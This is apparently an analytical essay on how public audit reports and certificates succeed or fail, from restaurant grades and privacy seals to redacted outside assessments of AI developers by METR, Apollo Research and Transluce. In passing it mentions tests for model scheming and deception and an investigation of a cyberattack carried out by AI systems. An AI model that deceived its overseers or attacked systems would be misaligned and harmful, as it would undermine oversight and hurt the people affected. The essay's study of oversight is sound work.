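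Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so those findings stand. But without the hospital result, nobody can tell how much the higher scores reflect cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also reports grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

The surviving revenue result is still encouraging for summary certificates. Diners who would never read an inspection report responded to a letter grade in the window when they were choosing where to eat. An AI safety grade on a chatbot's opening screen might get a similar response. It would also put the assessor under the same pressure as the inspectors, since all the commercial consequences would depend on one grade.

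Showing that such a grade made AI safer would be harder still. Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect from restaurant grades would be difficult to detect. Serious misuse of AI is rarer than food poisoning and probably just as uneven, so a few years without an incident after a new certificate would be very weak evidence that it worked.

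### Web privacy seals

Unlike the county's mandatory restaurant inspections, privacy seals were voluntary, and websites paid for them. A site that met the requirements of a certifier such as TRUSTe could put its badge on a registration form or checkout page. Visitors learned little beyond the fact that an outside body had approved the site. In 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

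In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Edelman tested whether the trust badge identified better sites, using data on about half a million popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a fresh email address in each site's forms, and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the programs a site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

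| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was weaker but still present among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same finding.

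A certificate should raise confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But based on the table, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites held a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Someone who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal, even though about 95% of certified sites were trustworthy.

Economists call the cause adverse selection. A dubious site has much to gain from the credibility of a certificate, so it will apply unless the standard excludes it. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and some of its rules only repeated existing duties, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. It earned fees only for the sites it certified. Edelman connects these low standards to Lizzeri's result that a certifier may prefer to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

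If visitors had understood this, they would have ignored the seal and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survived because some visitors were naive and others learned slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, which gave the seal a good reputation that later members could exploit. The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 61 in July 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are approximate because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

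TRUSTe also seldom acted against its members. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion and called its process rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first.

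Both accounts could be accurate. TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict spyware or the volume of email a site sent, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies in effect that visitors did not know the rules and took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. To that extent, the problem was an expectation gap, and a plain statement of what TRUSTe had not examined might have narrowed it.

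In November 2014, the FTC announced charges that TRUSTe had failed on more than 1,000 occasions between 2006 and January 2013 to carry out annual reviews of companies it had certified, although it said on its website that it reviewed every company each year. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC (2015) made the settlement final the following March.

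If TRUSTe's seal had shown the date of the last review, any visitor or journalist could have noticed that a review was overdue, unless TRUSTe had published false dates. No amount of detail would have replaced the missed reviews, but leaving out the date made them easy to hide. This is also a reason to put the date of the last review on even the shortest AI certificate.

The settlement gave the regulator more detail than the public. TRUSTe had to report more fully to the FTC each year on its programme for children's websites and keep records for ten years. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, campaigners asked the agency to publish those reports, and it refused. In 2017, TRUSTe settled with New York's attorney general over an allegation that it had failed to scan most or all of 32 customers' websites for tracking software on their children's pages, according to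 the law firm Hunton (2017).

Stricter checking seems to have helped, though it was hard to expand. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and evaluated them in detail. Only three of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, too few to show statistically that certified sites were more trustworthy than average. BBBOnLine had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

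Adverse selection is less of a threat among the few leading AI developers, because customers already have opinions about each of them and would notice if the least careful one held the most certificates. It is a greater threat among the thousands of little-known companies that sell chatbots and agents built on those developers' models. A bank choosing among these companies would have good reason to ask how many applicants a certifier has refused and how many certificates it has withdrawn.

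### Facebook's privacy assessments

Unlike TRUSTe's seal, Facebook's privacy assessments came with public reports, and a regulator supervised them for years. A 2012 FTC order required the company to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent firm assess it, first within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, kept the promises in their privacy policies.

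The FTC received Facebook's privacy assessments directly, while the public saw redacted copies. The FTC (2019) said in a court filing that it had released versions of the 2013, 2015 and 2017 assessments in response to information requests and posted them on its website. The campaign group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment, in which the accounting firm PwC concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness". PwC wrote this after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the personal data of 87 million users.

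Facebook had said that the redactions in its first assessment covered trade secrets and did not alter the auditor's findings, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Even if that was true, the redactions made the findings less useful. A reader who learns that controls were effective, but not which controls the assessor tested or how, learns little more than they would from a summary certificate.

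Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, examined the public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments. She called them heavily redacted and written in "almost impenetrable language", but she mainly criticized the assessment work itself. Both companies had chosen the attestation model, in which management makes claims about its controls and the assessor gives an opinion on those claims. Gray thought the assessments were probably SOC 2 examinations, based on their features.

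Management also chose the criteria in these assessments. AICPA had published detailed privacy principles with examples of suitable controls, but both companies used their own checklists. Gray quotes a security expert who compared this to a high jumper building the bar, setting its height and clearing it, while the certifier confirms only that a jump took place. The expert added that no one could tell how impressive the jump was unless the company's requirements and risk assessments were public.

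Google's checklist had seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme, employed people to work on it and adjusted it when the business changed. The assessor could support such points by confirming that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its staff. According to the report, the assessor had "independently tested" every control. In accounting, a test can consist of asking an employee a question, which is less demanding than a general reader would probably imagine.

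Gray also found that the public versions did not trace how personal data moved through the companies or out to others, and did not appear to cover whether users had understood and agreed to what happened to their data. Google's first assessment covered the period that the FTC scrutinised in a case about Apple's Safari browser, but the public version did not mention that case. Gray acknowledged that the redactions could have hidden some of this material, and she described her paper as a draft.

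FTC staff had far better access to the assessments of Facebook's privacy programme than the public did, and they also found them inadequate. In emails obtained by EPIC (2018), staff complained that the 2015 report did not show whether or how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on the programme, and they raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. Publishing the full text would have exposed the weak scope to outside criticism, perhaps earlier, but would not have supplied the missing work.

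Berkeley law professor Hoofnagle (2016) had reached a similar conclusion two years before the scandal. He points out that few people know accountants use "assessment" to mean something less intensive than an audit. He argues that the FTC's assessments did not do enough to ensure that data-heavy companies protected privacy and kept their promises. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, such monitoring matters because regulators rarely have the authority or political will to impose fines large enough to change how a dominant company behaves.

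A weak assessment can make enforcement harder. Gray cites a 2015 dissent in which an FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. If AI regulators accepted that argument, a developer could use a favourable report on easy criteria to defend itself against enforcement. Gray wanted the FTC to state that obtaining an assessment does not protect a company in this way.

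Two comparisons in Gray's paper suggest that better reports were possible. At about the same time, the Irish data protection authority, which set its own questions, reviewed Facebook and required 45 specific changes. A published review of Uber's privacy practices stated that a technical audit of the company's security controls was outside its scope. That short statement did more for the public than many pages of description, because it let a journalist explain that the reviewers had looked at policies and interviewed staff but had not checked what employees actually did.

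The FTC could demand more. In 2017, it accused another company, Upromise, of submitting assessments that were too narrow. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that by March 2019 the FTC was reviewing its light-touch approach amid criticism that it let companies choose the terms of their own oversight.

A later assessment of Facebook was much more critical. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a 230-page report whose assessor found "gaps and weaknesses" and "substantial" shortfalls in the privacy programme. The public version blacked out the explanation of these problems. This time the checking seems to have worked, and the main problem was the lack of detail. Users learned that the programme had serious problems, but not whether these concerned their messages, their photographs or the company's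 paperwork.

Some of the redactions seem to go beyond what security requires. MLex could not work out how many documents the assessor had examined, a number that would help readers judge how thorough the work was and be of little use to a hacker or competitor. If AI developers may redact their reports, a rule could protect certain facts from redaction, such as the criteria, who chose them, the amount of work, and the subject of each exception.

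### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

The regulator had copies of Facebook's assessments. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, instead leaves publication to thousands of employers. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must obtain an independent bias audit each year, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

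The required summary is short and compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the *impact ratio* for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. An applicant can understand that figure without knowing how the software works, and publishing it doesn't help anyone cheat the tool. The summary also leaves out a lot, including whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

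In 2024, researchers checked 391 employers for compliance and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own software qualifies. An applicant who visits the website of an employer with no posted audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law.

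The unravelling argument fails here, as it does among AI developers, because silence has too many innocent explanations. Requiring every large employer to declare publicly either that it uses no covered tool or where its audit can be found would remove much of the doubt. A missing declaration would be easy to spot, and a false one would be a clear offence.

Enforcement was also weak. When the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in 2025, the city agency in charge had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone that a required web page is missing.

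More detail in the 18 published audit summaries would not have told applicants anything about the other employers. For AI attestations, the comparable safeguard is a public register of which developers must have an assessment, which have had one, and when the next is due. The register would contain no findings, so developers could not object to it on security grounds.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

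The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Each company designated under these rules must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. The European Commission publishes the list of designated companies, so anyone can tell whether a missing report was due.

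The auditor assesses compliance with each of the law's obligations at the level of reasonable assurance and reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt them in a separate report, or to explain why it has not and what it has done instead. This resembles a control-by-control report with the developer's response attached, but it covers legal duties instead of the company's own controls, so a company cannot improve its result by writing an easy checklist, as Gray accused Facebook and Google of doing.

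Legal duties vary in how precisely an auditor can test them. Whether a platform lets users report illegal content is close to a yes-or-no question, but to decide whether it has taken reasonable and effective measures against risks to elections or public health, an auditor needs a standard that the law does not define. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about similar platforms because they interpret "reasonable" differently, so differences in the number of negative conclusions may reflect the auditors as much as the platforms. AI assessors would face the same difficulty with a duty to keep catastrophic risk "acceptable".

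The law also requires the company to give regulators the complete audit report. The company may remove information from the published version if it is confidential, or if publishing it would create significant security vulnerabilities, would undermine public security or could harm users. It must give regulators its reasons for each removal. Regulators, who have the power to object, can therefore compare the two versions and see what was withheld from the public.

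Under that arrangement, an AI developer could leave the words "Polish or Vietnamese" out of the public report while a regulator checked that security was the real reason. This would not help the bank, because it is not a regulator and the Digital Services Act has no intermediate version of the report for business customers. The platform also still selects and pays the auditor. The law requires the auditor to be independent and limits how long the same firm can stay, but a company that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a different one the following year.

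## What recent assessments of AI companies showed and withheld

The Digital Services Act sets rules for removing passages from an audit report, but AI developers and their assessors have mostly relied on varied private agreements. The public often sees the results of outside tests only as a short passage in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

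### Outside tests in system cards

OpenAI said in reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with private organisations including METR and Apollo Research. Assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. OpenAI said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant".

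OpenAI decides what is relevant, so if a system card contains nothing about a subject, readers cannot tell whether the assessor never looked, found nothing, or found something that OpenAI left out.

For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems. OpenAI calls this open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. The bank in the earlier example could learn from such a list that outsiders had examined the model's hacking skills, but not whether the misuse filter works in Vietnamese.

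METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, also publishes results on its own website, where it can explain its methods at length. However, in a note on its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR also listed what it had received, including the final model, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

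The power to approve a report gives a company more control than the power to redact it, because withholding approval can stop publication altogether. METR warns readers in its note that OpenAI could have changed the text, but they have no way to find out whether it did.

An assessor can avoid such conditions by working without the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, as partnerships. Anyone can download the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so METR didn't need permission to test them or publish the results. But it had no access to staff or internal records, which an assessor needs to judge whether a company's controls work. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, though developers have given it access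 and free use of their models.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If models help build their successors, a developer's models could improve faster than its safety measures, and outsiders would have less time to react to each new model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw test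 scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Months of interviews and work with internal documents roughly match the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, though METR studied one question rather than the whole company.

Most of the team judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. The team based this judgment partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The table lists the main figures as reported by Bot Mutiny and Brinsa.

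| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall speed of improvement, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team |
| Growth of the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
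| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR published the results of other choices, so readers can give specific reasons for disagreeing with its conclusion. Someone who thinks the comparison should include every developer's models might prefer an estimate closer to 1.4 than to 2. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

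METR also published results from informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, with a warning that they were very loose evidence. On average, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This differs from how fast the models improve, because an employee can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run. METR's own answer was about two, which few readers would guess if a developer quoted the figure of 12 in a one-paragraph summary.

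### What Anthropic removed

Readers of the public report can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its first paragraph that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely.

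METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see which parts of the argument rest on hidden evidence, unlike Facebook's users when the company blacked out the explanation of "substantial" shortfalls in its privacy programme. But METR found some redactions hard to explain clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

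*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming conclusion in the assessment, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On this point, the long report gave the public little more than a summary certificate would.

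Anthropic said the missing material was left out because it was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". Disclosing it would help competitors rather than attackers, who would benefit from knowing the untested languages in the bank example. Withholding it is good for Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for doing so. If faster AI research is itself dangerous, publishing details that help every laboratory speed up could do more harm than leaving the public without them.

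Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions on both grounds. He also accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if the alternative was no report. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let Congress see the full evidence without making it public.

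Readers tend to speculate about what hidden evidence shows. A buyer as sceptical as those in Grossman's model would assume the worst, and Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. METR describes the redacted evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Without that statement, readers could easily have taken the redactions as proof of something dramatic.

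Many people will have read only the news coverage. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentions only later that the claim is restricted to well-specified tasks. An assessor cannot prevent this, but it can put the main qualification in its own opening sentence, so that a journalist who copies the sentence will include it.

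### How the public wording differed from the private version

Anthropic had published its own view of the speed-up three months earlier, in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Brinsa, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gave investors the same message, that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

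METR had also received a private version of the Risk Report. Brinsa quotes from both. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

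The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", agreed with Anthropic's central estimate. But it would be equally true of a speedup of 1.2 times, which would cut a year's research to ten months, and one of 1.97 times, which would cut it to about six. The wording also left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the speedup was above or below 2.

That doubt mattered because Anthropic uses a factor of two in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches a threshold of dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold concerns progress in capabilities and the August sentence concerned the speed of research, so the two figures are not interchangeable. Still, anyone who read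 that Anthropic was below two would have been unlikely to think that it might be close to a threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the week METR published the review, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already.

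Her post is evidence that a heavily redacted report can still be useful. An informed outsider could compare METR's published estimate with a published rule and reach a different conclusion from the company's. She could not have done that with Anthropic's August sentence, or with a certificate saying that an assessor had reviewed the Risk Report and agreed that the risks were low.

The omitted words, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", probably would not have helped a competitor. Whatever the reason for the omission, an assessor reviewing a public summary should check results close to a threshold. The summary should include how close they are and how sure the developer is, which takes one sentence and reveals nothing about methods.

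By contrast, the bottom line of an earlier METR review, taken alone, leaves out a criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but thought Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish it.

Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too crude, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which METR spent the autumn investigating. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated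 any key field.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report, one of the version it first received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers could see both the original faults and Anthropic's proposed fixes. A one-line certificate that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true, but readers would have assumed that Anthropic's argument was sound, and the miscounted response would have stayed private. Publishing both reviews is a good model for exceptions that a developer fixes before publication, since a report that described only the corrected version would hide how the developer performed without outside pressure.

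Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the company had not published, including internal tests and monitoring. In its February review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this information out. Readers should not assume that an assessor who sees secret evidence has any role in deciding whether it should be secret.

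### Who can redact, delay or veto a report

The terms of access are unusually public because several assessors insisted on publishing them. Anthropic announced its latest arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. It had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it cannot share everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

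Only three weeks after this announcement, METR reported that its assessment was missing evidence. That assessment had begun in August, so Anthropic may apply the newer terms differently. But the episode shows that what a redaction covers matters more than how many words it removes, because a redaction on a narrow subject can still remove most of what a reader needs.

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before the findings are published. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

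Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, with an agreed right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the pilot's terms on redaction in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. The table compares these two agreements with the one behind METR's autumn assessment.

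| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | That they occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
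| Other limits | The company could decline requests for data | Statements by staff need confirmation | No published results on internal-only models |

All three assessors can tell readers when redactions weaken a conclusion. This right is the most valuable part of the agreements, since it reveals none of the developer's secrets and keeps readers from assuming that the assessor skipped work that was only left out of the report. Apollo Research's right to refuse redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable is also important, but it will be hard to enforce. Nearly every unfavourable finding about an AI company rests on some confidential fact, so the company can usually cite confidentiality instead.

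Under the rule about staff, if an engineer told Apollo Research that the team had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo Research could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo Research could establish it another way, perhaps from test records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that most often contradicts official documents.

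Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would matter little to the bank, which can buy only released models, but much more to anyone worried about what happens inside the company before a release. At Anthropic, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's account of the METR assessment. Under a restriction like Transluce's, METR could not have published the higher figure.

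Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redaction to the committee. As under the Digital Services Act, someone with authority will see both versions. But unlike the European regulators, who answer to the public, this committee belongs to the foundation and answers to its board.

As part of the six-week pilot, Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an established international standard, omits this information.

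Critics have focused more on access than on publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx says employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

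An assessor with no access to a company's internal messages has fewer secrets to redact, so its report may look more open than METR's report on Anthropic while containing less information. Readers who judge reports by how little the company redacted could therefore rank the less informative one higher.

The four groups on OpenAI's list will also do different kinds of work. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may improve safety a great deal, but a deployer should not count it as a fourth independent check.

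### How much evidence an assessor could publish

Cotra (2026) argues for a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wants assessors to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists need to trust only that the assessor is not lying, not that its judgment on hard scientific questions is sound.

She gives three reasons. AI companies could learn each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which system cards and risk reports rarely allow. Independent scientists, who do not profit from faster development, could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell good assessors from lenient ones, whereas an assessor that published only a verdict could hide poor work.

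The first reason conflicts with Anthropic's explanation for its redactions, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from the reports and Anthropic fears that they will. Both can be right about different material. A description of how a company monitors its models for misbehaviour would mostly help rivals become safer, whereas a description of how it organises training runs might mostly help them develop models faster. An assessor could therefore press for full disclosure of material that mostly improves safety and accept redaction of material that mostly speeds up development, although some evidence will do both.

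Cotra also doubts that AI is ready for much "verifying" and "auditing". Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. ISAE 3000 similarly requires suitable criteria for an assessment. If she is right, a certificate about this risk would be of very little use at present, however careful the assessor, and a detailed account of the evidence would be much more useful. The argument is weaker for ordinary controls, such as release approvals and access reviews, which assessors already know how to test.

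METR came close to Cotra's standard in its investigation of a cyberattack that OpenAI's AI systems carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its August 2026 report includes an appendix on methods but leaves out the prompts and code that the investigators used. Cotra believes a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as she can. She works for METR, and nobody has tested her claim on readers. But the claim is much stronger than what METR said about its Anthropic report, where it regretted how much readers had to rely on its judgment.

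The subjects may explain much of the difference. An investigation of a past attack is mainly about what the AI systems did, and a company can often describe a weakness once it has fixed it. The speed of research at Anthropic depends on current methods and plans, which still have commercial value. AI attestations will contain both kinds of material, so a single report could reasonably describe a past incident in detail and training only briefly.

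An assessor that has to leave evidence out can still be honest about the gap. METR has put a statement about missing evidence at the top of several reports, and has changed the wording to fit the facts. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In its review of the August Risk Report, it said that it had described every important redaction. In the acceleration assessment, it said that most of the best evidence was missing. Statements that vary this much are more informative than the critical audit matters that many companies' auditors repeat from year to year.

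These arrangements remain voluntary, and few companies take part. They show that a developer can open its records to an outsider for months, keep real secrets out of the report, and still let the outsider publish a conclusion the developer might not welcome. They also show that a public report can be useful without giving away too much. They reveal little about developers that have refused such access, or about what Anthropic would do if an assessor found something that threatened a product or its share sale. A company can also decline to repeat an assessment that went badly without telling outsiders why.

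None of these reports was written mainly for deployers either. A bank can learn from METR that Anthropic's models are improving quickly and may change often, but not which controls failed in the service it buys or what to do about them.

### Whether developers act on published findings

Homewood and colleagues expect a published, detailed report to give a developer strong reasons to fix problems. The best available test of this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Its researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations on advanced models, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had responded.

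The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Policymakers did somewhat better by a looser measure, with some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

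Developers may have done more than these figures suggest. Suppose an assessor reports that tests in Polish and Vietnamese are missing, and the developer quietly runs them before its next release. The study would count that as no response, even though the bank's customers would be safer. Developers also have reasons not to credit the assessor explicitly, since doing so confirms that the earlier version had a fault. The 86% therefore measures how often public evidence of a response was missing, and it probably overstates how often companies did nothing.

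An undocumented fix has limited value for a deployer, though. The bank would still not know whether it could offer its chat service in Vietnamese, and would have to run its own tests or ask the developer. It also could not tell a developer that repairs faults quietly from one that ignores them.

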